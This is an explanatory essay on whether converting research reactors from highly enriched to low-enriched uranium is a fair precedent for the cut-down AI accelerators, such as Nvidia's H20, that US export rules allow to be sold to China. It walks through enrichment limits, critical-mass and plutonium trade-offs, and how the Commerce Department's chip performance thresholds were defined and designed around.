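# Converting Research Reactors to Low-Enriched Uranium as a Precedent for Downgraded AI Export Chips

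## Background: research reactors, AI accelerators and the proposed parallel

Research reactors are nuclear reactors run to produce neutrons rather than electricity. Since 1978 a US-led program has moved them off highly enriched uranium (HEU), which a government or terrorist group could use to make a bomb. The program replaces it with low-enriched uranium (LEU), which is unsuitable for a bomb, and aims to keep the same science going. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of AI accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic behind systems such as ChatGPT, and chip firms have designed cut-down versions that the rules allowed them to sell. Both policies rely on a weaker product, in the hope that customers can continue civil work without access to the capability that worries the US government.

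The strength of the reactor precedent depends on where each policy sets its limit, how much performance remains below that limit, and why the people involved accepted it.

### Research reactors and their fuel

Students and future power-plant operators train on research reactors, where they can reach parts that are inaccessible in a power station and practice handling abnormal conditions. Other users place samples in or next to the core. Neutrons there turn some of the silicon in a crystal into phosphorus, which makes very uniform semiconductors for high-power electronics. They also produce medical isotopes such as molybdenum-99, which decays into the technetium-99m used in more than 80% of diagnostic nuclear medicine. Engineers expose steel and reactor fuel to damaging levels of neutrons to learn in a few years how a part will age over decades. Physicists direct neutron beams out through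 the shielding to study the inside of materials, including the movement of lithium ions in a working battery. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) describes all these uses, and its committee found that no other kind of neutron source could yet serve the whole range.

The usual measure of a research reactor's performance is neutron flux, the number of neutrons that cross a square centimetre each second. For many users, flux determines whether the work is possible. Medical isotopes decay within hours or days, so a reactor has to make them quickly, at a flux of around 10¹⁴. Californium-252, which operators use to start up nuclear reactors, forms in quantity only when nuclei capture several neutrons in rapid succession, which takes a flux of around 10¹⁵. In 2016 only two reactors in the world produced californium-252, one in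 the United States and one in Russia. Testing a material for sixty years of service in a power plant takes three years even at twenty times the plant's flux.

HEU made much of this possible. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium with 20% or more uranium-235 counts as HEU and anything below that as LEU, a boundary based on the physics of weapons. With more uranium-235 in each cubic centimetre of fuel, a designer can build a smaller core with a higher power density, which increases the flux. The first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, reached 200 watts in 1942. Within twenty years, according to the National Academies, average flux had risen by nearly nine orders of magnitude. Flux has not greatly exceeded its mid-1960s level since then, because designers cannot cool the core beyond a certain power density.

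The fuel went abroad under the Atoms for Peace policy. In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the United States would share its nuclear research with scientists who wanted it for peaceful purposes, reversing the secrecy that had followed the Manhattan Project. The speech led to hundreds of research reactors, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne-Led Effort Shrinks Global Nuclear Weapons Risk* (2022). The United States at first meant to export only LEU, but in the 1960s operators built more powerful reactors and raised the power of existing ones, which required more uranium-235 in the core. Suppliers kept the existing fuels, which had fairly low uranium density, and raised the enrichment to 90–93% instead of developing a fuel that packed more uranium into the same volume. Most research reactors soon ran on HEU, including many that could have used LEU,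 and some operators later admitted that they had never considered anything else. HEU was therefore partly a shortcut, and the later program had to develop the denser fuel that suppliers had not developed in the 1960s.

According to the US Department of Energy, the United States exported about 25.6 tonnes of HEU for peaceful use between 1957 and 1996, with a peak of more than 2,500 kg in 1967, and stocks of fresh fuel built up at many sites. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, made it hard to keep treating these exports as ordinary trade. Fuel enriched to 93% needs no further enrichment before use in a nuclear explosive, and research reactors, especially those at universities, have lighter security than weapons plants, as Physics Today's *Reactor conversions need time not more money* (2016) points out. A government could divert its own fuel, or someone could steal it. Iraq later tried diversion.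 According to Scientific American's *U.S. Plan to Put Weapons-Grade Uranium in a Civilian Reactor Is Dangerous*, Saddam Hussein secretly ordered a crash program in 1990 to extract HEU from foreign-supplied reactor fuel for a bomb, and only the war over Kuwait cut it short.

The Carter administration responded by restricting HEU exports. It pledged to avoid new commitments to supply significant quantities of HEU, except for projects of unusual merit, and required the president's direct approval for any supply above 15 kg. In 1978 the Department of Energy also set up the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors program (RERTR) at Argonne, a government laboratory near Chicago, to work on conversion, which means replacing a reactor's HEU fuel with LEU fuel while the reactor stays in service. Argonne describes the work as developing the necessary technology, both for fuel and for the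 uranium targets used to make medical isotopes in reactors.

RERTR's founders wanted reactors to switch to LEU without significant penalties in experiment performance, operating cost, reactor modifications or safety. This demanding condition gave reactor operators a reason to listen, but it didn't settle which penalties are significant. A physicist who has lost a tenth of the neutron flux may well disagree with an official whose concern is nuclear weapons. The program has since changed its name more than once. The NNSA, the nuclear security agency within the Department of Energy, now runs it and reports that 111 reactors have been converted or verified as shut down.

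### Accelerators and the controls of October 2022

A current AI model consists largely of a very long list of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer processes vast amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. Both require enormous numbers of simple calculations that a chip can do in parallel. Graphics chips happened to be good at this, and their use for training around 2010–2012 started the present era of AI (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). AI accelerators are specialised chips descended from those graphics chips. Nvidia, an American company, dominates accelerator design.

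Training takes more computation than any other part of developing a model. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten thousand times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, according to Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. No single chip can do that in a useful time, so developers run thousands of accelerators together in one data centre for months. Producing a single answer, known as inference, takes very little computation by comparison, but a company with millions of users has to produce a great many answers at once. Training needs fast arithmetic and fast links between chips, while inference is often limited by how fast a chip can read its own memory. The two are less separate than they used to be. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, argues that inference has become central to training itself and to raising the abilities of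 models already in use.

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and applies export controls, began to restrict sales to China of the most capable accelerators and the equipment for making them. On Belfield's reading, the main aim was to limit the ability of adversaries, particularly China, to buy or build high-end chips for data centres. Gregory Allen, who worked on AI weapons at the Department of Defense, gave the military reason in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), saying that both governments regard the technology as "foundational to the future of military superiority". The danger is harder to quantify than that of reactor fuel, because a physicist can work out how much HEU makes a bomb but nobody can do the same for accelerators. The claim behind the controls is that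 more computing power gives a country better models and more copies of them, and that some of their uses will be military.

Nvidia designed the H20 accelerator in response to the 2023 export rules. In *EMERGENCY POD*, the researcher Lennart Heim described it as a typical case of a firm building a chip just below a new export threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip of the same generation. However, IFP rated the H20 as 20% faster at inference than the H100, which the rules kept out of China.

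### The parallel, and the quarrel over nuclear analogies

With both reactor fuel and AI chips, a supplier offers a weaker product for civil use and withholds a stronger one because of what else it could be used for. In this parallel, LEU fuel corresponds to the H20, and HEU fuel to an unrestricted chip such as the H100.

Conversion replaced HEU fuel that a supplier had already delivered to a working reactor, and it ended that reactor's need for more. A downgraded chip, by contrast, is a new sale that removes nothing the buyer already has and adds to the buyer's computing power. The case for selling it therefore depends on whether the buyer would otherwise have bought from someone else, smuggled the better chip, or gone without.

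Writers often compare chips to nuclear material, drawing on uranium enrichment, export controls, inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A detailed comparison with reactor conversion appears to be missing from the literature.

Sastry and colleagues drew the parallel early, in a February 2024 appendix on "the compute-uranium analogy" ("compute" is the field's word for computing power). They compare two production lines. In the uranium line, mills turn ore into yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into LEU or HEU. In the AI line, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on the chips yields a model below or above some level of capability. Both lines are slow, expensive and possible to monitor, so they suggest tracking chips much as governments track uranium, with unique identifiers, records of where each item goes, and inspections. Chips might be easier to control in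 one respect, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting states, oversees.

The appendix lists weaknesses in the comparison. Chips emit no radiation that port detectors could pick up. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to build one, whereas anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can skip the training and no longer needs most of the chips. The caveat most relevant to reactor conversion is in a footnote. Because a chip does the processing and is not the material being processed, it is closer to a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, and the data centre is closer to the enrichment plant. The conversion parallel treats the chip as the fuel. If the footnote is right, a downgraded chip is more like a slow centrifuge, and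 a buyer can compensate by installing more of them, whereas accumulating LEU fuel does not produce a practical bomb unless the fuel is enriched further.

Belfield, a co-author of that paper, later proposed a treaty called the "Secure Chips Agreement". Members would export large quantities of advanced accelerators only to states that met the safeguards of an international AI agency, much as Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ties nuclear exports to the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Suppliers would have leverage because chips go out of date within a few years, which makes them hard to stockpile and forces buyers to return for the next generation. Belfield conceded that such a regime encourages smuggling, but wrote that most assessments found the leakage relatively small. That judgement now looks too optimistic, as Allen told NPR that billions of dollars' worth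 of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China, including its military research organisations. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that the company had not knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them there.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the boldest version of the comparison. Its authors, an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They would require a licence for every sale, notice of every resale, on-site inspectors and verified disposal of old chips. They argue that the amount of compute largely determines what an AI system can do, just as the amount of fissile material influences a weapon's yield. They most want to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, and hope China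 will come to guard its own chips for the same reason that Washington wants Russia to keep track of its fissile material. Their comparison reflects the fear of theft, one of the two concerns behind reactor conversion, but it fits the H20 badly because Nvidia made that chip for customers in China, the target of the 2022 controls.

By 2026 the comparison had become a slogan. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, likened such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". In Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*, Huang replied that a billion people own Nvidia's graphics chips and that he recommends them to his family, but would not recommend atomic bombs. That is a fair answer to Amodei, but it doesn't address the comparison with uranium,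 which also has civil uses that governments promote. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the uranium comparison with him in April 2026, Huang called it "a lousy analogy" and gave the stronger reason that China can make chips itself.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, rejects the parallel more fully. It objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, while the nuclear application that matters most to governments is the weapon. This objection is somewhat weaker against reactor conversion, because that program existed to protect civil uses. It does point to a practical problem, though, because nobody could list the uses of AI accelerators the way a committee can list those of research reactors. The commentary also denies that AI has any input that suppliers can withhold as they can withhold plutonium or enriched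 uranium. Smugglers move chips, Chinese firms may eventually catch up, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. On this view, export controls can delay the spread of a technology but cannot prevent it.

The commentary's remaining objection weakens the conversion parallel most. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old, crude one changes its standing, whereas AI's value rises gradually with its performance. The commentary grants that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might be a similar threshold, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. Patel, who defends the uranium analogy, agrees that the value rises gradually. He told Huang that his argument did not depend on a key threshold of compute, because any additional compute helps to train a better model. The commentary concludes from this that nuclear-style control does not suit AI, while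 Patel concludes that every chip sold to China does some harm. Under either conclusion, a downgraded chip is not an obvious counterpart to LEU, because a weaker product removes a danger only if the danger mostly goes away below some level.

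## Why the uranium line was drawn at 20 percent

Most of the danger from uranium disappears gradually as enrichment falls, with no sudden physical change at 20 percent. American officials chose that figure in 1954. They had advice from weapons scientists about which uranium could make a bomb, and they also worried that reactors designed for less enriched fuel would cost more.

### Critical mass

When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei and keep the reaction going. Others escape through the surface or are absorbed by uranium-238, the isotope that makes up nearly all the rest of the metal. In a small lump, so many neutrons are lost that the reaction dies out. A larger lump keeps more of them because it has less surface for its volume. The critical mass is the smallest amount in which the reaction sustains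 itself, and it gives a rough idea of how much material a weapon would need. A reflector, which surrounds the uranium and sends escaping neutrons back, reduces the critical mass.

Lower enrichment means a larger critical mass, because more of the metal absorbs neutrons without contributing to the reaction. Glaser (2006) calculated the effect for spheres of uranium metal in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*.

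| Enrichment | Bare critical mass | Critical mass with a thick reflector |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 53 kg | 12 kg |
| 45% | 185 kg | 36 kg |
| 19.75% | 782 kg | 144 kg |
| 10% | very large | 753 kg |

Uranium enriched to 19.75%, the usual fuel of a converted reactor, has nearly fifteen times the bare critical mass of uranium enriched to 93%. Dilution accounts for only part of the difference, because a bare critical mass of the weaker fuel also contains about three times as much uranium-235. At 6% and below, a bare sphere of any size cannot sustain a chain reaction.

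An enrichment limit therefore applies to each kilogram of fuel, and a buyer gains little by placing several small orders. Glaser's example is a 30-megawatt materials-testing reactor that runs 300 days a year. On 93% fuel it uses about 31 kg of uranium a year, so its operator would receive a bare critical mass in less than two years. On 19.75% fuel it uses about 136 kg a year, and receiving a bare critical mass would take almost six years. With a thick reflector, the times fall to about five months for the 93% fuel and thirteen months for the 19.75% fuel. LEU is also less suitable for a weapon in other respects, so critical mass alone understates the difference between the two fuels. Glaser concluded that keeping fuel below 20% practically rules out its direct use in a nuclear explosive, especially a crude one.

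Quantity still matters between 6% and 20% enrichment. Research reactors use modest amounts of LEU, so collecting enough for a weapon is hard, and the people who first proposed the 20% line knew this.

### The rule of 1954

After Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech, the United States prepared to export research reactors. Customers wanted high enrichment because it increased neutron flux. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran both the weapons and the civil nuclear programs, had to decide how much enrichment it could safely offer. Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, advised that uranium enriched to 10% was unsuitable for any practical weapon.

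Lawrence Hafstad, a senior official at the Commission, then proposed a rule in two parts, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an expert group, describes in IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025). The United States would export nothing above 20%. Between 10% and 20%, it would also cap the total amount of uranium that any one country held:

maximum kilograms of uranium = 2 / C^1.7

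Here C is the enrichment as a fraction, so a country could hold 100 kg at 10% but only 31 kg at 20%. The original line limited both the enrichment of the fuel and the amount a country could hold. The quantity limit was strict by later standards. Glaser's reactor uses more than four times 31 kg of LEU every year, so no country could have run one within Hafstad's cap.

Early exports followed the recommendation. The cap on quantity later disappeared, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defined all uranium below 20% as "indirect use" material, meaning that a country would have to process it further to use it in a weapon. In its domestic rules, the Commission exempted any quantity of uranium below 20% from its strictest security requirements after a study in the mid-1960s. Its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, adopted the same threshold for physical protection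 in 1979.

Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), whose article in *Science* reopened the question, could not establish why regulators set aside the Los Alamos finding, because the details remain classified. They suggest the likely reasons were that uranium between 10% and 20% was rare outside research reactors, a single research reactor held too little for a practical weapon, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would raid several reactors at once. An industry panel that advised the Commission also expected future power stations to run on plutonium, a much more attractive bomb material, so a little extra risk from uranium may have seemed unimportant. If this account is right, the exemption for unlimited quantities depended on assumptions about how people would use the fuel.

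According to IPFM, the United States and the Soviet Union ignored the 20% limit for a time during the Cold War and supplied reactors fueled with weapon-grade uranium to about forty countries that had no nuclear weapons. The United States revived the limit for new reactor exports after India's 1974 nuclear test.

### Enriching LEU further

A country with an enrichment plant can enrich LEU to weapon grade, and starting with 19.75% fuel leaves it much less work to do. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, while 19.75% fuel contains about four, so the plant that made the fuel has already removed about 136 of the 140.

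Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The calculation starts with a value function for uranium of enrichment x, where ln is the natural logarithm:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x / (1 − x)]

An enrichment plant splits its feed into a richer product and a poorer waste stream, called tails. If F, P and T are the masses of feed, product and tails in kilograms, then:

separative work = P × V(product) + T × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

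To make 1 kg of 90% enriched uranium, a plant that discards tails at 0.3% needs 218 kg of natural uranium (0.711% U-235) and 193 separative work units (SWU).

Uranium can be enriched to 90% in two stages, first to 19.75% and then to 90%. Making 1 kg at 19.75% takes about 47 kg of natural uranium and 37.8 separative work units (SWU). Making 1 kg at 90% takes 4.61 kg of this LEU, which has already required 4.61 × 37.8, or about 174 SWU. The second stage takes only another 19 SWU, so about 90% of the work (174/193) is done by the time the uranium reaches 19.75%. This is also why Iran's production of uranium at about 20% caused such concern.

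The result is less damaging to the 20% line than it sounds, because lower limits have the same weakness. On the same assumptions, ordinary power station fuel at 5% already embodies about 71% of the effort, and uranium at 10% embodies about 83%. Separating isotopes is hardest at the start, when the plant has to process a lot of material to extract a little uranium-235. Halving the limit from 20% to 10% would leave more work for a country that wanted to enrich the uranium to weapons grade, but still far less than the full effort.

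The protection comes mainly from the country's need for an enrichment plant, a capability that Kemp and colleagues note only a small handful of countries control. A country with a large plant has little reason to touch reactor fuel that international inspectors are watching, since it could start from undeclared natural uranium. The head start is most useful to a country with a small plant. Iraq's crash program, for instance, included a plan to further enrich the 80% fuel from its Soviet-supplied reactor. In Glaser's model, fuel near 20% still carried the lowest overall risk for a country with very little enrichment capacity, but as he assumed more capacity, the difference between HEU and LEU shrank and eventually stopped mattering.

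### Plutonium, and the case for just under 20%

Lowering the enrichment also makes the reactor produce more plutonium, which can fuel a bomb too. Uranium-238 turns into plutonium when it absorbs a neutron and goes through a short chain of radioactive decays, and LEU contains far more uranium-238 than HEU does. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the two risks in research reactors as a see-saw, with the uranium more dangerous at high enrichment and the plutonium at low enrichment.

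This risk has precedents in India and Israel, which both made plutonium for their weapons programs in facilities officially classed as research reactors, outside international safeguards. However, a country must extract the plutonium from highly radioactive spent fuel, which takes specialised facilities and is harder than removing uranium from a fresh fuel element.

Glaser compared the risks by calculating what a year's operation of his 30-megawatt reactor would yield at each enrichment. He assumed a country could use both materials and counted the reflected critical masses of each. He then gave less weight to uranium at lower enrichments, because a given number of critical masses of LEU is less useful to a weapons program than the same number of HEU. In the resulting scores below, a higher score means greater risk.

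| Enrichment | Plutonium made per year | Uranium score | Plutonium score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0.08 kg | 3.88 | 0.02 | 3.90 |
| 45% | 0.52 kg | 1.03 | 0.13 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 0.77 kg | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 19.75% | 1.07 kg | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 1.80 kg | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 5% | 3.02 kg | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Replacing 93% fuel with 19.75% fuel increases plutonium production about thirteenfold, but it cuts the total score by almost 90% because the uranium risk falls so much. Below about 15% enrichment, plutonium accounts for most of the total, which starts to rise again. The total is lowest between 15% and 20%, so Glaser called the existing limit a reasonable and even optimal choice for conversion.

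Glaser's figures make a much stronger case against high enrichment than against a limit somewhat below 20%. The totals at 19.75% and 10% are nearly the same, and a small change in how he discounted the uranium could reverse their order. He called the analysis highly simplified and admitted that any comparison of uranium with plutonium needs ad hoc assumptions. He also considered a less capable country or group that could use only the uranium, and only in a crude device. In that case plutonium no longer offsets the benefit of lower enrichment, so the risk keeps falling as enrichment falls, although it is already close to zero at 20%.

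Because the two enrichments have such similar scores, reactor performance decides between them. Fuel at lower enrichment needs more uranium to keep the same amount of uranium-235 in each cubic centimetre. Glaser's reactor needs about 1 gram of uranium per cubic centimetre at 93% enrichment and 4.8 grams at 19.75%, which matched the densest standard fuel available when he wrote. It would need 9.5 grams at 10% and about 19 grams at 5%, the density of solid uranium metal. A designer who cannot reach those densities has to build a bigger core, which lowers the maximum neutron flux. Going below 20% would therefore make the reactor much less useful to scientists while reducing the combined risk very little.

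In the early 2000s, designers were again considering fuels enriched to between 20% and 50% for new research reactors. Glaser argued that this had no technical justification, since the risk rises once enrichment passes 20% under every set of assumptions he tried. But by his scores, 30% fuel carries only a sixth of the risk of 93% fuel, which is a fair argument for interim fuels of 30% to 45% where the alternative is to keep using weapon-grade uranium.

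### The dispute over uranium between 10% and 20%

Nuclear engineers call uranium in this range high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU. Converted research reactors use it, but the recent dispute is about power stations. Most power reactors today use fuel enriched to 3% to 5%. Many proposed smaller reactors need HALEU, and their designers usually favour 19.75% because extra uranium-235 nearly always makes the design easier. Energy Central's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* adds that HALEU allows higher power levels and longer fuel life, which helps the economics.

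A single core in one of these reactors may hold from hundreds of kilograms to several tonnes of HALEU, much more than a research reactor holds. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's lobby group, asked the government to make more than a hundred tons of HALEU available each year by the end of the decade. Congress has since provided billions of dollars for producing reactor fuel, including HALEU.

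Kemp and colleagues, including the weapons physicist Richard Garwin and the nonproliferation scholar Frank von Hippel, argue that this makes the 20% line unsafe. They estimate that a large enough quantity of uranium enriched above about 12% could make a practical weapon, and that one power reactor might contain enough. They cite J. Carson Mark, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos for almost three decades and told Congress in 1984 that uranium was usable in weapons down to 10%. They warn that if HALEU became a standard fuel, countries could legally acquire large stocks of it and be only days from a bomb, without enriching it further.

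They propose restricting power reactor fuel to below 10% to 12% enrichment. They also want security-relevant quantities of fuel above that limit moved from Category II, where guards must detect a theft early, to Category I, where they must prevent it. Category I is the standard for comparable quantities of HEU and plutonium. They expect this to have only modest economic consequences for many reactor designs.

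Kemp and colleagues' conclusion differs from Glaser's less than it seems to. Glaser studied a reactor that uses 136 kg of LEU a year, and even then he gave the uranium a low score rather than zero in the hands of a capable country. Kemp and colleagues consider reactors that hold tonnes, and they accept that a single research reactor's supply would not have made a practical weapon. Their argument brings back the half of Hafstad's rule that later regulators dropped. It counts against treating everything below 20% as harmless in any amount, but not against replacing 93% fuel with 19.75% fuel in research reactors, where the quantities remain small.

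The technical claim is hard for outsiders to check. The paper uses published data and a simple formula, and it asks for experts at the US weapons laboratories to test the conclusion with better tools. Because the Department of Energy promotes HALEU, the paper also calls for an independent body to review the laboratories' work.

The nuclear industry and some engineers objected quickly. The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, sent *Science* an open letter raising concerns about the article. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the case for a weapon unconvincing in several respects. They argue that governments should set the limit by weighing the benefits of civil nuclear technology against the risk, and that a lower maximum would have a "real and meaningful"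 effect on the technology. Weighing benefits against risk is a sensible way to choose a limit, and the Atomic Energy Commission did something similar in 1954, but it doesn't favour 20% in particular, because the benefits of HALEU and the amounts in circulation have both grown since then.

NNSA administrator Jill Hruby replied in January 2025 that the risk depends on the type of reactor and on the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel, and that the agency was finalising plans to commission a National Academies study. IPFM reported signs that the study would go ahead despite the change of administration that month, but it appears not to have come out by October 2026. Meanwhile the NNSA has become a supplier of the disputed material. Its nonproliferation office dilutes surplus HEU to HALEU for industry, according to the agency's *DNN Sentinel* (2026).

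Lyman continued his work on security in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025), which examines how much HALEU should trigger the strictest protection in projects involving hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes.

US regulators have since moved part of the way towards Lyman's position. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June and open for comment until 27 July, would relax many security requirements and save the industry an estimated $557 million to $1.01 billion over thirty years. But it would also make owners of HALEU protect it more strongly against theft. The Union of Concerned Scientists, where Lyman directs work on nuclear power safety, condemns most of the proposal in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026).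 It welcomes the HALEU provision, however, and says the proposal recognises HALEU as more dangerous than regulators had assumed.

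## How export rules define a permitted chip

In October 2022, BIS set its first limit on AI accelerators by picking specifications that chip firms print on their data sheets and setting a threshold for each. It had no equivalent of a critical mass to guide it. Nvidia then designed chips to stay within the thresholds, and BIS has changed its criteria three times since.

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled chips by their performance, whoever was buying, and presumed that it would refuse most licence applications. BIS wanted to limit the chips' use in weapons design (including nuclear weapons), military decision-making and surveillance, but an online retailer can use the same accelerator as a weapons laboratory. Its existing rules on buyers and uses generally applied only when an exporter knew that a sale would help a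 prohibited project, and BIS argued that China's policy of merging civil and military industry made such projects hard to identify.

### October 2022: arithmetic and interconnect

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached two thresholds at once. One was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) of interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which chips exchange data with one another, counting traffic in both directions. According to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), BIS left out traffic with volatile memory, the kind of memory an accelerator works from. The speed at which a chip read its own memory therefore did not affect whether it needed a licence.

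For the other threshold, BIS multiplied the number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers involved, and set the limit at 4,800. Many accelerators can do twice as many operations by switching from 16-bit numbers to less precise 8-bit ones, but multiplying by the bit length gives them the same score either way.

The A100 was Nvidia's leading accelerator before the H100. It performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its links to other chips carry 600 GB/s. The score and the link speed only just reach the limits, which suggests that BIS chose the limits with the A100 in mind.

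A chip was restricted only if it reached both thresholds, so Nvidia needed to cut only one specification, and it cut the interconnect bandwidth. The A800, its version of the A100 for China, has links of 400 GB/s and keeps the A100's full arithmetic score and memory bandwidth. For the H800, Nvidia reduced the H100's links from 900 to 400 GB/s. The H800's connection to its host computer adds 128 GB/s, but the total of 528 GB/s is still under the limit. Nvidia could therefore sell the H800 to China without a licence, even though its arithmetic score stayed at 15,832, more than three times the threshold.

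Limiting the interconnect was reasonable because slow links leave the accelerators in a large training run waiting for one another's results. In theory, the limit would hinder the largest training runs and leave smaller jobs unaffected. But engineers can partly compensate by dividing the work so that chips exchange less data, and a slow link has no effect on a job that fits on one chip.

### October 2023: TPP and performance density

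The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had asked the public whether these chips needed a broader or different control. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed interconnect bandwidth from the test, kept the old performance threshold of 4,800 and added a limit on performance density, which BIS said was meant to prevent future workarounds. A chip now needed a licence if it crossed either limit. The A800 and H800 both exceeded 4,800, so they lost their exemption at once.

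The 2023 rule also gave the arithmetic score its present name, total processing performance (TPP), and defined it more exactly:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

performance density = TPP / die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. BIS counts the chip's highest theoretical speed. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, BIS uses the highest score. Nvidia often lists twice the speed in its data sheets, assuming that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros and the chip skips them, but BIS disregards this shortcut. BIS also counts only the area of dies made with modern, three-dimensional transistors, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

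The performance density test closes a gap that a limit on TPP alone would leave. A designer could divide an H100 into four smaller chips with a TPP of 3,958 each, all below 4,800, and the buyer could connect them again. The law-firm alert *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* describes combining small chips in this way as one of the workarounds that BIS wanted to prevent. Dividing the chip reduces its area as well as its TPP, so each quarter keeps the H100's density of about 19 and still needs a licence. The density test applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. Dividing the H100 into ten chips with a TPP of 1,583 each would therefore avoid the test, but connecting that many chips takes extra money, space and power.

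The thresholds, which Export Compliance Daily lists in full, divide chips into two categories. BIS created the lower category because chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training AI models.

| Category | TPP | Performance density | For sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any | licence |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | notice to BIS |
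| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | notice to BIS |

Exporters of chips in the lower category could use a licence exception after notifying BIS, which could then object. According to Baker McKenzie, BIS excluded some chips not meant for data centres, including certain high-end gaming chips.

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more avoided the notice requirement only if its density was below 1.6, which required more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. Chip factories can print a single die of about 858 square millimetres at most. A single-die accelerator that Nvidia sold to China without involving BIS could therefore have a TPP of just under 2,400 at most, half the 4,800 limit.

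### How the H20 fits

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within these thresholds. The company rates the chip at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 296 trillion 8-bit operations, and builds it on the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100.

H20 TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368 (or 296 × 8 = 2,368)

H20 performance density = 2,368 / 814 = 2.91

Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which includes the gain from skipping zeros. Without that gain, the speed is 989.5 trillion.

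H100 TPP = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

H100 performance density = 15,832 / 814 = 19.45

The H100's TPP and density are both more than three times the limits for a licence. The H20's are about half those limits, but they are much closer to the limits for notifying BIS. A chip with a density between 1.6 and 5.92 would need a notice if its TPP reached 2,400. The H20 has a density of 2.91, and its TPP is 32 points, or 1.3%, below 2,400. Any chip with a TPP above 1,600 would also need a notice if its density reached 3.2, and the H20's density is 9% below that.

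The large die helps the H20 pass, because the same TPP on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have a density above 3.2. Nvidia kept the full-size die of the H100 and sold it with 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance, an expensive use of silicon that makes sense mainly because of the export rules. The narrow margins support Lennart Heim's description of the H20 as a chip built just below a threshold.

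Nvidia had no reason to cut any specification that BIS didn't count. It gave the H20 the H100's full interconnect of 900 GB/s, more than twice what the H800 has. The H20 also has more memory than the H100 and about 19% more memory bandwidth. The table compares the versions that Nvidia sells for its large servers. The A100 and H100 are the original chips, and the others are based on them.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect bandwidth | Specification cut |
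|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s | none |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s | interconnect |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.45 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | none |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.45 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s | interconnect |
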